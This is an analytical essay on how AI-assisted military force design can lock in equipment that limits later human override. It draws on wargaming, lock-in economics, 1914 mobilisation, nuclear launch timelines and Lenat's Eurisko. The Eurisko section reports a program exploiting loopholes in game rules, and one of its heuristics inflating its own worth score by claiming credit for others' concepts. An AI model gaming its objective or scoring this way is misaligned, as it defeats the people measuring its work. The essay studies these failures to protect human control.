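# AI in force design and the human control it leaves possible

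## What force design is, and how a design can limit later human control

Force design means deciding what a military's future force structure should be. Force structure is a military's units, equipment and people, and how it organises them. A navy, for example, has to decide how many submarines it will want in twenty years, how many mechanics to start training now, and whether a new patrol ship should be crewed (built to carry people), uncrewed (built with no place for them) or optionally crewed (built to work with or without people aboard).

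Force design decisions stay in effect after the people who made them have left. A warship can serve for thirty years, so some of the officers who will command it at the end are still at school when planners fix its layout. If the planners leave out bunks, a galley and a steering position, those officers will not be able to put a crew aboard, even if the law lets them order it. Planners now use AI to search for promising forces, simulate them in battle and help play out imagined wars. This raises the question of whether anyone checks, when software helps to pick the force, that people will still be able to stop the force, redirect it or take it over.

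### From a threat to a funded programme

In the United States, force design feeds an annual system called Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the system's official aim is to give the Department of Defense the "most effective mix of forces, equipment, manpower, and support" that the money allows. This is already an optimisation problem in outline, with effectiveness as the objective to maximise and the budget as the constraint. People still have to decide what "effective" means, because the aim does not define it.

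In the planning stage, which comes first, officials under the Under Secretary for Policy compare the national strategies with likely threats and write guidance on which forces to develop, with advice from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Each service then draws up a funding plan, and a central office for cost assessment leads the analysis of how present decisions will affect the future force. The Congressional Research Service notes that the funding plans cover five years. This is a short period compared with the thirty years that a ship will sail.

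The candidates for a funding plan come from analysis, experiments and wargames. A wargame is a structured simulation of a conflict, played by people, software or both, that planners use to test plans and forces. General David Berger, then head of the US Marine Corps, relied heavily on wargames when he began to redesign the service in 2019. Ambler, Nix and Reese (2026), in *Five Wargames Every Force Design Process Needs*, count twenty major games in the first two years. They complain that neither the Marines nor the wider department ever wrote down a proper sequence for such games, and they propose one.

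In their opening game, players consider only whether the world 10 to 20 years out will pose a problem that calls for a different force. If it will, players take on the problem twice under the same force limits, once with existing ways of fighting and once with a proposed new one. The next game is meant to make the current force fail, because the failures show where the gaps are. In another game, players measure those gaps and turn them into requirements, meaning the performance that new equipment must deliver. Players try out candidate systems only at the end, preferably with younger people taking part, since they will have to use the systems.

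Ambler and colleagues see high institutional risk when a game produces requirements. They cite Rear Admiral Ernest King, who remarked in 1935 that the rules for aircraft in the navy's wargames rested on opinion as much as experience, since naval aviation had not yet been tested in war. Opinions used at this stage become specifications, and omissions presumably carry through in the same way. If nobody in the game asks for a way to board the ship and steer it by hand, no requirement for it exists, and the players who later try the candidate systems have no reason to notice that it is missing. Who takes part in the game also matters more than it used to, because the department has abolished its central requirements system and directed the services to validate their own requirements.

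A design becomes harder to change as equipment moves from concept to service. The British Ministry of Defence divides the life of its equipment into six stages: concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, in-service and disposal (Ford, 2015). Moving a ship's bulkhead at the concept stage requires changing only a few drawings, but once the ship is at sea it requires time in dry dock. RAND, a US research organisation, sensibly recommended that SEA 5000, an Australian warship programme, draw up a road map early to show how taking one path affects the others.

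### Where optimizers and AI come in

An optimizer is any procedure, AI or not, that searches many options for those that score best on a stated measure. Planners can use one, such as a fleet-design algorithm, to generate candidate forces, or use one to refine the design of a single ship. AI can also play a side in a wargame, run the simulations that support it, or summarise the results for the people who decide.

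AI summaries deserve more suspicion than they usually get. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that AI systems filter the information that reaches commanders and so shape the options they think they have. The paper is an opinion essay, mostly about operations, and contains no measurements, but the same mechanism applies readily to force design. If a program searches a million possible fleets and gives a planner ten, the planner will choose among those ten. Annett and Giordano also report that both congressional committee versions of the 2026 defence act directed the department to integrate commercial AI and set up oversight of it, with force design among the purposes.

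People are still in charge of force design. They name the threat, set the budget, choose the measure and sign the contract. In the sequence that Ambler and colleagues propose, people also play and judge the games, while software supplies the physics and the simulation. The worry about control applies even with this division of labour.

### The five parts of override capacity

Override capacity is people's practical ability to stop, redirect or take over a system. It consists of access, skill, staff, information and time. It differs from formal authority, which is the legal right to decide, whether or not anyone can carry out the decision.

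Suppose a navy sends an uncrewed ship towards a disputed strait. Overnight the two governments reach a deal, and the admiral orders the ship home, but the other side is jamming the ship's radio link. Although the admiral has full formal authority over the ship, the only remaining way to turn it around is to fly a few sailors out to it by helicopter.

To take control of the ship, sailors need access to its controls, and they can't steer it if the designers left out the hatch and the wheel. They need skill, which they lack if nobody has steered this class of ship by hand since the sea trials. The navy needs enough trained staff, and perhaps the only three people with the training are on leave or on another ocean. Everyone needs information, because a ship that has stopped reporting may be sixty miles from its last known position. The sailors also need time. If the ship reaches the strait in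 four hours and their helicopter takes six, they will arrive too late to take control.

Any one of these failures is enough. The ship needs both a wheel and a boarding team, so spending more on one does not make up for lacking the other.

More general work on control supports the same view. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a repeating loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, plus enough capacity to deal with obstacles. Information belongs to the sensing part of the loop, and access belongs to the intervention part. The paper also shows why time matters, using the example of a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year and so will never keep a room warm, however powerful the boiler. It also distinguishes what a system can do from what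 it will do in operation. A heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard but have a setting that never lets it use that power. Similarly, a ship's wheel may be able to steer the ship but go unused because the rules forbid anyone to touch it.

### The risk argument in steps

The argument that optimizers could erode human control through force design runs as follows.

1. An optimizer scores only what people tell it to score. This is true by definition.
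2. Override capacity costs money, weight and space, and planners rarely score it. Both halves are empirical. The cost is easy to believe, while the claim about scoring needs evidence from real programmes.
3. Designs without override capacity win. This follows by logic if the budget is tight and override capacity adds nothing to the score. Whether those two conditions hold in a given programme is empirical.
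4. The winning designs last for decades. This is empirical, and it depends on the equipment and on everything built around it.
5. Later leaders keep their formal authority but lose the means to use it. This is empirical too, because they might be able to rebuild the means before they need them.

To illustrate the selection step, suppose a navy has $1,200 million and a choice of two ships with identical weapons. The uncrewed ship costs $100 million. The optionally crewed one costs $120 million because it also has bunks, fresh water and a bridge. A program that maximises the number of missiles at sea buys twelve uncrewed ships rather than ten optionally crewed ones. The ability to carry a crew affects its choice only through the price. If a planner adds the constraint that every ship must have a bridge, the same program buys the ten optionally crewed ships.

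No step needs a hostile AI or even a clever one, and a spreadsheet would be enough. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the general case. A person cares about several attributes of the world, all of which draw on limited resources, and gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. As the machine increases the mentioned attributes, it takes resources from the rest, and under the conditions of the model the unmentioned ones end at their minimum. The paper proposes either including everything the person cares about in the objective or letting the person update the objective as results come in. The second remedy works far better for software than for ships, because a new objective doesn't change a hull that the yard has already welded.

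The theorem is about a model, though, and real attributes do not always compete. A crew that can take the wheel can also repair a pump, so if the score counts days at sea, having a crew aboard may raise it enough to justify the space for bunks. The selection step fails wherever override capacity improves the score enough to offset the resources it uses.

Chin and colleagues stress a related point about whole organisations: people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Their examples include staff cuts made on the false assumption that AI can do the work, and deskilling, which is the loss of a skill, in a person or an organisation, after a machine takes over the work. (Writers on gradual disempowerment extend the idea to entire societies.)

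### Why designs last

The claim that designs last draws on the economics of lock-in, a state in which an earlier choice has become too costly or slow to reverse, even if another would now be better. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, starts with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. The more drivers keep left, the more reason others have to keep left. One side gets ahead by chance, and eventually everyone drives on it. After that, no small inducement will get any driver to switch.

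His formal model has two technologies, A and B, and two types of buyer who arrive in random order. R-buyers naturally prefer A and S-buyers prefer B, but each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. If n_A buyers have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, an R-buyer gets a_R + r·n_A from A and b_R + r·n_B from B, where a_R is larger than b_R and r is the gain from each earlier adoption. R-buyers choose A until B's lead, n_B − n_A, exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r. Past that point both types choose B, so its lead can only grow.

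Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives a numerical version. The natural preference is worth 2 and each adoption adds 0.1, so a lead of more than 20 adoptions is permanent. Because the lead changes randomly until then, like the score in a coin-tossing match, nobody can predict the winner.

The winner need not be the better technology. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, gives an example in which technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 in value for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Each adopter chooses A because it is worth more at the time. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 had it been adopted as often.

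The famous example is the QWERTY keyboard, described by David (1985) in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop the typebars from jamming, and mechanics at Remington largely finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 such machines, and rival designs were already eliminating the jamming problem. QWERTY still became the standard, which David attributes to touch typing, which used Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices wanted machines that typists already knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Rival manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, while retraining typists was expensive, so the manufacturers adopted QWERTY.

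This literature identifies four sources of lock-in, including sunk costs, learning and coordination, and each could plausibly arise in a navy. Sunk costs can make a ship the navy has already paid for worth running even when a new one would be better. Puffert calls this the most trivial kind of lock-in, since it ends when the equipment wears out. Lock-in from learning lasts longer. A navy that spends twenty years operating ships from a control room gets good at it, while its old ship-handlers retire without training successors. Coordination causes lock-in when one party will not change unless others do too, as when a railway will not change the width of its track unless its neighbours do.

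Complementary equipment may be the source of lock-in that is hardest to undo. George Stephenson took his track gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, from a set of horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. None of the original equipment is still in use, yet over half the world's railway routes have that gauge, because new wheels must fit old track and new track must fit old wheels. An uncrewed fleet likewise comes with piers, data links, repair yards and training schools built for it. A replacement ship that needs a crew fits none of them, so the choice of an uncrewed fleet can persist after all the original ships are gone.

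### The objection that harmful lock-in is rare

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have criticized this literature for decades, starting with the keyboard. In *The Fable of the Keys*, they found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival, the Dvorak layout. David had cited a US Navy experiment that favoured the Dvorak layout, but Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) point out in *Path Dependence* that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak supervised the experiment.

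Liebowitz and Margolis make an even better theoretical point in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, where they sort cases into three degrees. In the mildest, an early choice persists and does no harm. In the next, it turns out badly, but nobody could have known. In the strongest, people passed up a better option that was known and feasible, and only this counts as an avoidable error. They doubt that markets make many such errors. In Arthur's second case, the owner of B could sell below cost at first and profit later, and buyers who could see the whole table would choose B together.

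Puffert answers that foresight is usually poor when a technology is new, and that Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with David's account of typing lessons. Both replies seem fair, but neither proves a case of avoidable, harmful lock-in. Anyone who says that militaries are stuck with bad designs also needs to show that the lock-in was avoidable and harmful.

But the objection is weaker for armed forces than for typewriters. Liebowitz and Margolis limit their finding to private markets and write that less is known elsewhere. They concede that poor arrangements might last a long time where a state or its military controls the proceeds, because nobody can profit by fixing them. Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* that some political courses of action become almost impossible to reverse. The Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the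 Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008) quotes his reasons why politics is prone to this: it depends on collective action, it is dense with institutions, those in power can use their authority to gain more of it, and it is complex and opaque. A defence ministry fits that description fairly well. However, a ministry can order everyone to change at once, which typists could not do.

The risk argument does not depend on showing that the outcome was avoidable, as Liebowitz and Margolis require. An admiral in 2050 whose ship has no room for a crew cannot put one aboard, whether or not the planners of 2026 could have known better. Avoidability does matter for deciding what planners should do now. They already know the alternative, which may be better and would cost as much as a bridge and some bunks.

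### The case for leaving people off

Uncrewed systems spare lives. Sailors on a ship that sails into missile range may be killed, so a planner who removes the bunks from its design may be making the most humane choice available. Removing them also saves money, which can buy more ships, and twelve ships may protect a convoy and the people in it better than ten.

A person on board is not always the best check, either. Tired and frightened people misread instruments, and jamming cuts a crew off from its government just as it would a computer. Enemies can also board through a hatch meant for a friendly boarding party. A navy could address the recall problem without a crew by programming the ship to turn for home when its link fails. An enemy could then send the ship home by jamming it, but the navy might reasonably accept that.

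Some philosophers doubt that control is good in itself. Chin and colleagues discuss Nyholm, who argues that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not. Nyholm adds that some forms of control over AI may not be good either. Vacek replied that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable. Chin and colleagues do not insist on direct control of AI systems, as long as people keep control of the things they care about.

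These are strong reasons not to put a bridge on every ship, but much weaker reasons to leave ships with a bridge out of the comparison. If a planner compares twelve ships that head home by themselves with ten that people can board, and picks the twelve, others can examine and dispute that judgement. If the search discards the ten before anyone sees them, nobody has weighed the two options.

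## Two cases before AI, the war plans of 1914 and missiles in silos

Even without computers to help, military planners discarded options before anyone could weigh them. In 1913 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, dropped the army's separate plan for a war fought mainly against Russia. Sixteen months later, his emperor asked him for something very similar. In the early 1960s American officials began putting nuclear missiles in fixed underground silos. Since then, presidents have faced the prospect of having only minutes to decide whether to fire those missiles or risk losing them. No AI took part in either choice, and in both cases the leader had full formal authority.

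### The evening of 1 August 1914

At five in the afternoon on 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German forces to mobilise. His very short order, published by German History in Documents and Images as *The Kaiser’s Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, called for the army and navy to be made ready "in accordance with the mobilization plans" and set 2 August as the first day of mobilisation.

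Moltke had already left the palace when a message called him back. The German ambassador in London had telegraphed that Britain seemed willing to keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack it. The Kaiser therefore told Moltke to march the whole army east, against Russia.

Moltke refused, answering that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men, because it took a year of hard work to prepare and could not change once settled. If the Kaiser insisted, he would get "a disorganized mob of armed men with no arrangements for supply", in HistoryNet's version of the reply. Moltke also objected on strategic grounds, because France was mobilising too and he did not believe that Britain could stop it from attacking Germany while the German army was in Russia.

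Moltke and the Kaiser settled on a compromise. Moltke would complete the deployment on both frontiers and could then move as many troops east as the Kaiser liked. But the plan required a division to occupy Luxembourg on the first day to secure its railways, and the chancellor warned that this would wreck the British offer. The Kaiser bypassed Moltke and had an aide order the division to stay out. When Moltke protested that he needed those railways, the Kaiser told him to use others. At about eleven that night, a telegram from King George V showed that the offer had been a misunderstanding. The Kaiser told Moltke to do as he pleased, and the division was again ordered into Luxembourg.

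Most of this comes from Moltke, who wrote it down after losing his post, when he was ill and had no notes. He had every reason to show that he'd had no alternative. He also wrote, though it hardly helps his case, that he was convinced the Kaiser would never have signed the mobilisation order if the London telegram had arrived half an hour earlier.

### How the timetable became rigid

Barbara Tuchman's popular history *The Guns of August* (1962) made the scene famous. Moltke imagines 11,000 trains, scheduled ten minutes apart, falling into chaos, in a passage retold by Chicago Boyz (2018). Tuchman also writes that a single army corps needed 140 trains. At ten-minute intervals, one corps would fill a railway line for more than 23 hours, with the next corps close behind.

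A planner who wants the army at the frontier as soon as possible leaves no gaps in the sequence of trains, because every gap delays the trains behind it. This makes the plan efficient but rigid, since one late train holds up all those that follow. A train that changes destination needs a free slot on another line, a locomotive and crew, food and water along the way, a ramp where horses and guns can get off, and a route back for the empty wagons. Staff officers worked all this out by hand, in yearly cycles that began each April. They planned for speed within the capacity of the lines, and the ability to change direction afterwards was neither an objective nor a constraint.

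Until 1913, German planners kept an alternative plan for deploying in the east. The 1911–12 version, translated in *Deployment Plans, 1893–1914*, placed four armies on the eastern border. The planners expected to overstrain the railways and to have to move troops again after unloading them. One of the armies would not be ready to move until the twenty-third day of mobilisation. Even the eastern plan had never sent the whole army east. In this version, the four armies contained fourteen army corps, while another twelve stayed in the west to face France.

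Moltke then cancelled it. This in effect prevented Germany from fighting Russia without first fighting France (Stein, 2021, *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*). The one remaining plan sent seven of eight armies west. Moltke had never believed that France would stay neutral, and a second plan meant extra work every year for a contingency he thought close to impossible. The decision does not seem careless, but it rested on a judgement about which war would come and removed the means of acting on any other judgement.

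Moltke also changed the plan to avoid marching through the Netherlands, partly so that a blockaded Germany could go on trading through Dutch ports. The invasion now had to pass through a narrow corridor by the Belgian fortress of Liège, which the army had to seize in the first days of the war. Stein notes that this early attack left even less time for diplomacy.

According to Stein, the political leadership explicitly approved the generals' operational planning and accepted its influence on policy. The same ministers readily overruled the General Staff on budgets and on its calls for preventive war.

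### Whether the plan left no choice

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor gave the strong version of the argument its name in *War by Timetable* (1969). He argued that once the trains started, they had to continue to their destination, because a government that stopped them would see its plan unravel and might never get another chance. The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* sets out this view and a rival one, in which Europe's opposed alliances caused the war and the railways only sped it up. Ham thinks in *War by train timetable* that stopping the trains was hard but technically possible.

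Staabs (1925), in *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on Two Fronts"), went further and claimed, according to HistoryNet's summary, that Germany could have moved four armies, about a million men, east in ten days. General Hermann von Staabs (usually spelled Staab in English accounts) had run the General Staff's railway section until Wilhelm Groener took it over in 1912. In August 1914 Groener ran the trains and Staabs commanded an infantry division, though popular accounts often put Staabs in charge of the railways. Staabs learned what Moltke had told the Kaiser only after the war, and replied with this 85-page book, based on the old operations plans.

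Ten days looks optimistic. The officers who drew up the eastern plan of 1911–12 had a year to do it and still expected one army to need 23 days before it could advance, though troops can be unloaded sooner than they can be made ready to march. Staabs was also defending his old department's reputation. But he knew the railways, and Groener's staff would have had a few days to work in, because reservists had to join their regiments before most of the troop trains could leave for the frontiers.

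What strikes me as most damaging to Moltke's answer is simpler than any of Staabs's calculations.

 Moltke told the Kaiser on the spot that it could not be done, without first asking Groener.

Historians have mostly doubted that timetables forced unwilling governments into war. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg grants that Russia's general mobilisation on 30 July cut short a negotiation that might have succeeded. At three that morning the German chancellor had demanded that Austria accept a negotiated settlement, and Britain was also becoming more active. But military preparations had prompted the talks too, because the governments started to bargain seriously only when those preparations made war look likely. Trachtenberg adds that Russian leaders knew the danger, since they tried to keep their early preparations secret. Dale Copeland,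 replying in the same forum, argues that Germany preferred a continental war to any settlement, in which case the timetable would have mattered even less.

David Stevenson places the influence of the railways earlier. His *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (2016) describes a 1913 agreement between France and Russia to build lines that would bring Russian divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster by 1917–18. The German General Staff feared that its plan would soon stop working. On this account, railways made war in 1914 more tempting than war in 1917, but did not make it unavoidable.

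On 1 August the Kaiser could stop part of the army's advance, but he had no prepared way to redirect it. Moltke did not distinguish between three options that differed in feasibility. Sending the whole army east in good order within days was probably impossible, since nobody had a plan for it and even the old eastern plan moved little more than half the corps. Sending a large part of it east, late and in some disorder, was probably possible. Moltke thought this would be suicidal with France mobilising, but that was a judgement about France, which the Kaiser could overrule. Halting at the border was clearly possible, because the Kaiser ordered it for Luxembourg and was obeyed for a few hours.

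Nobody can say how a turn east would have gone, because the British offer fell through the same night. *War Planning*, a study of the 1914 plans, describes anxious planners on other staffs sometimes making last-minute reversals and improvising major changes. The lock-in was also easier to reverse than a warship's, because the General Staff could have restored its eastern plan with about a year of work.

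### Minutes to decide

A nuclear missile in a silo is vulnerable because it cannot move. The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos across the northern Great Plains. Russia has known the position of every silo for decades, and an accurate warhead can destroy a missile in its silo. A president warned of an attack can therefore either fire the missiles before the enemy warheads land, which strategists call launch under attack, or wait and probably lose most of them.

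A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of its engines within about a minute. Officers at the warning centre in Colorado then spend a few minutes judging whether the signal is real, and ground radars can confirm it only later, once the missile rises above the horizon. If the officers believe the warning, the Pentagon connects the president to senior commanders, who explain the options. The president chooses one and reads out a code to prove his or her identity. The Pentagon sends the order, two-person crews check it and turn their keys, and their missiles launch within a few minutes, after which nobody can recall them.

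All those steps must fit within the same 30 minutes, and the missiles must also get clear before the first explosions. That leaves the president perhaps ten minutes to decide, and less if the attack comes from a submarine near the coast, whose missiles might land in fifteen minutes or under. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. The president has complete formal authority, since no one else has to agree to the order. Of the five parts of override capacity, time is the scarcest, followed by reliable information.

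### The false alarm of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the warning centre in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and the silo missiles. It looked convincing because it followed the pattern American officers expected of a real attack.

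The duty officers called a conference to assess the threat. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, fighter aircraft took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without the president on board. Meanwhile, officers bypassed the computer and checked data from the satellites and radars that were supposed to be feeding it. None had detected a launch. About six minutes after the alarm, the officers concluded that there was no attack.

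The false alarm began when test data simulating an attack got into the live warning system, whose computer passed it on as real. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated this alarm and others that followed in June 1980, when a faulty chip produced false counts of incoming missiles. The Air Force later built a separate test site so that exercises would no longer have to run on the working computer.

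Officers found the error and the alarm never reached the stage of a presidential decision, so defenders of the system can fairly say that it worked. The officers caught the error because they had a second source of information that did not pass through the faulty computer, and time to consult it. But checking took about six minutes, as long as Reagan thought he would have for the whole decision. If the fault had been in the satellites themselves, the officers might have had to wait for the radars.

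### How submarines add time

Submarines carrying nuclear missiles change this calculation because an enemy cannot find them reliably. A president who receives a doubtful warning can wait for radar to confirm it, or for the first explosion, and still retaliate from the submarines the next day. Britain, which relies on submarines alone, could respond even after an attack had destroyed its government. Each prime minister writes a sealed letter to the submarine commanders, who open it only in that case. This arrangement would not work for missiles that had to launch within half an hour.

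So the choice of equipment can give leaders more time or less, and it can do both at once to leaders on different sides. An American submarine lets Washington wait, but if it patrols close to Russia, its missiles would give Moscow less warning than missiles from a silo in Montana.

The United States has missiles on submarines as well as in silos, which weakens the claim that silos force a president to act. The president can accept the loss of the silo missiles and rely on the submarines. As with Moltke's trains, the constraint lies partly in the hardware and partly in what leaders and their advisers believe they must not lose. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, still thought the temptation to use the silo missiles was dangerous enough to call for scrapping them altogether.

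Defenders of silos reply that the missiles make an attack much harder to plan. An enemy who aimed two warheads at each of 450 silos would need 900, more than half of the 1,550 that the New START treaty allowed Russia to deploy. Without the silos, an enemy could hit the submarines in port and the bombers on the ground by striking a handful of bases. The silos are also a hedge in case someone learns to track submarines. And launch under attack is optional. The Obama administration told planners in 2013 to reduce its role, and the Biden administration wrote in its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* that the United States did not rely on it.

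The argument about 900 warheads is good, but it does not depend on a quick launch, because the silos would absorb just as many warheads if the president had decided in advance never to fire on warning alone. A fast launch adds the enemy's fear of hitting empty silos, but it also brings the risk of acting on a false alarm. Congress has repeatedly favoured speed in its annual defence acts, which have barred the Pentagon from lowering the missiles' alert level or deploying fewer than 400 of them.

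### Promises of human control

Governments have also promised to keep people in charge of nuclear use. In the defence act that Joe Biden signed in December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, but it attached no penalty. A stricter 2023 bill would have denied federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it before the session expired.

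In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said so together. They signed no treaty and did not agree on a definition of control or a way to verify it. The statement does not bind their successors, and Biden left office two months later.

The American policy and the Lima statement are both worth having because they rule out handing the launch decision to a machine, but neither gives the person who decides more time. A president who picks an option from a list six minutes after a computer error complies fully with both. Gaining more time would require changes to the forces and the plans for using them, such as a firm decision to ride out an attack and retaliate from the sea. Meanwhile, the Air Force is preparing a new silo missile, Sentinel, which it intends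 to keep in service into the 2070s.

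## How a program designs a fleet, from Eurisko to present-day fleet models

Moltke's staff planned their trains for speed and left out the ability to turn them round. A computer search can leave things out in the same way, as in a well-known example from a game. In July 1981 Douglas Lenat, an assistant professor at Stanford University, entered a fleet of imaginary spaceships in a wargame tournament in San Mateo, California. He had designed the fleet with his own AI program, Eurisko. He won without ever having played the game or watched anyone play it, and won again a year later under different rules.

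### The tournament

The game was Trillion Credit Squadron, part of a science-fiction series called Traveller. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on up to 100 ships, and over a hundred pages of rules fixed what everything cost and did. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) explains that players first designed individual ships, trading armour against agility or fuel against weapons, and then combined them into a fleet that had to meet some overall conditions. The battles needed little tactical skill because the fleets' designs usually decided the result.

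A ship had about fifty features, each with roughly ten possible values. That gives some 10^50 designs for a single ship, too many for any computer to try. The publisher, Game Designers' Workshop, had used a linear programming model (a standard way to find the best mix under fixed constraints), which produced a fleet of about twenty huge ships. Most players brought similar fleets, and Lenat gave Eurisko one to start from.

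### How Eurisko searched

Lenat began by typing in 146 concepts from the rulebooks, such as agility, armour and the various weapons. Each concept's record included its "worth", a number from 0 to 1,000. The energy gun's worth fell from 500 to 100 over many simulated battles, because a ship could carry enough armour to make the gun useless against it.

The program then repeated the same cycle. It changed the number, size or weapons of the ships, threw out any fleet that broke the rules, and simulated a battle between the fleets that remained. It listed how the winner and loser differed, generated several general rules that would have favoured the winner, and checked those rules against earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it built new fleets that followed one and broke the others, and simulated more battles between them. At first it changed the fleets at random, but it increasingly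 followed the surviving rules, which favoured more ships, smaller ships and thicker armour.

Lenat called these rules heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but guarantee nothing. Eurisko also started with some very general ones, and *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) traces particular designs to them. One was to make a single thing fill two roles. Players normally brought fighters into battle on carriers, so the program tried fighters that carried just enough equipment to get there alone and then jettisoned it. The game's rules also required part of the fleet to wait behind the lines as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders, so a damaged ship at the front could change places with a fresh one at the back.

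This work took 1,300 hours on Xerox workstations. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports about 10,000 simulated battles, or roughly eight minutes each, which fits Lenat's range of two to thirty minutes. After every twelve hours or so of running, Lenat read the results, deleted heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and the program 40%, and said neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the unusual designs, while he recognised the value of some and caught mistakes that would have wasted a lot of time.

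### Why the fleet looked absurd and won

The 1981 fleet had 96 ships. Of these, 75 were of one slow, heavily armoured type that carried many small missile weapons and no big gun. Most opponents had about twenty fast, thinly armoured ships, each built around an enormous gun.

In the most common kind of battle, the first exchange of fire left the enemy with 15 ships and Eurisko with 81. The second left them with 11 and 70. After two more, Eurisko had 46 ships and the enemy had one, which it lost in the next exchange. Eurisko lost far more ships than it sank, but the enemy ran out first. Eurisko's second opponent did some calculations and resigned before firing a shot.

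A few ships in the fleet had special jobs. In one simulated battle, a tiny, unarmed lifeboat had been the only survivor on its side, and the enemy could not hit it round after round. Eurisko therefore included a small, extremely agile lifeboat that could face the enemy alone while the other ships withdrew for repairs. It also included a ship for killing enemy lifeboats in case another competitor had the same idea, but none did. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that the lifeboat would let him restart the battle whenever he was losing, and the opponent surrendered.

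Experienced players jeered at Eurisko's fleet, which had hardly any large weapons. They designed their own ships by analogy with real ones, but a real navy cares about many things that the rules left out. The tournament restored a winner's fleet to full strength after every battle, so the fifty ships that Eurisko lost in a typical victory did not weaken it for the next one. *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's blog post that lists the fleet, gives the main type of ship a crew of 131. Fifty of those ships would have carried about 6,500 people, whose deaths did not affect the score.

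When a hit killed crew members, the rules cut the number aboard to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. In response to the 1982 rules, Eurisko had damaged ships fire on themselves and sink so that they would not slow down the fleet.

Lenat called Eurisko's discoveries "synergistic loopholes rather than genuine naval insights" and expected few of them to help real ship designers. His aim was to win the tournament, and loopholes were enough for that. He thought Eurisko's lack of common sense had helped, because the program started with few assumptions about what a good fleet looked like.

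Lenat also wrote that a program that learns physics from a simulator built on Newton's laws may rediscover those laws but will never discover relativity. In the same way, the ability to recall a ship will count for nothing in a search for fleet designs if no simulated battle requires it.

Eurisko's internal worth scores had loopholes too. Johnson describes a new heuristic whose worth kept rising although it did nothing useful. It found the most highly rated concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

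The organisers tried to fix the game for 1982. They banned the repair of damaged ships, which made the lifeboat nearly worthless, and according to Johnson they issued the final rules only a week or so before the tournament. Lenat thought the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. Many of Eurisko's general heuristics still applied, and the program won with a fleet that was almost the opposite of the first, made up mostly of very fast ships with no armour. The organisers then told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he stayed away.

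The tournament organisers learned over two holiday weekends that their rules were faulty, and suffered some embarrassment. A navy that optimises its fleet against a faulty simulation might not discover the fault until it is at war. Planners may do better to test a simulator with a search like Eurisko's before they trust it, and to treat any absurd winning fleet as a sign that the rules are missing something.

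### How good the evidence is

Most of the story depends on Lenat's word. For the results and the full 1981 fleet, he refers readers to a report in a magazine for Traveller players. Pete, a player who tried to reconstruct the events on a fan forum, places the fleet list in the magazine's tenth issue. But in *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, an exchange between players, a collector who had nearly every issue could not remember any such article. Pete could not find the 1982 fleet anywhere, and *Note to Self* also reports failing to find it.

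The surviving list for 1981 does add up to 96 ships. Its prices total about 1.23 trillion credits, which is over the budget unless players got a discount for building in bulk. It gives a crew of 131, not the 101 in Lenat's story, though he may have meant another type of ship. *Note to Self* also says that there were three national tournaments in 1981, each with its own winner, and no play-off, so Lenat's statement that the victory made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States seems generous.

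Sceptics have suggested that Lenat designed the fleet himself and used the program mainly to simulate battles. For decades outsiders had no way to check. In November 2023, after Lenat's death, enthusiasts found Eurisko's source code in an archive of old Stanford files. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that one of them soon had it running almost unchanged, but does not mention anyone repeating the fleet search. The 60/40 split therefore remains Lenat's own estimate. The fleet that came second in 1981 was similar to his, though less extreme, so a clever player could probably have found the loophole without Eurisko.

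### A fleet model for an air force

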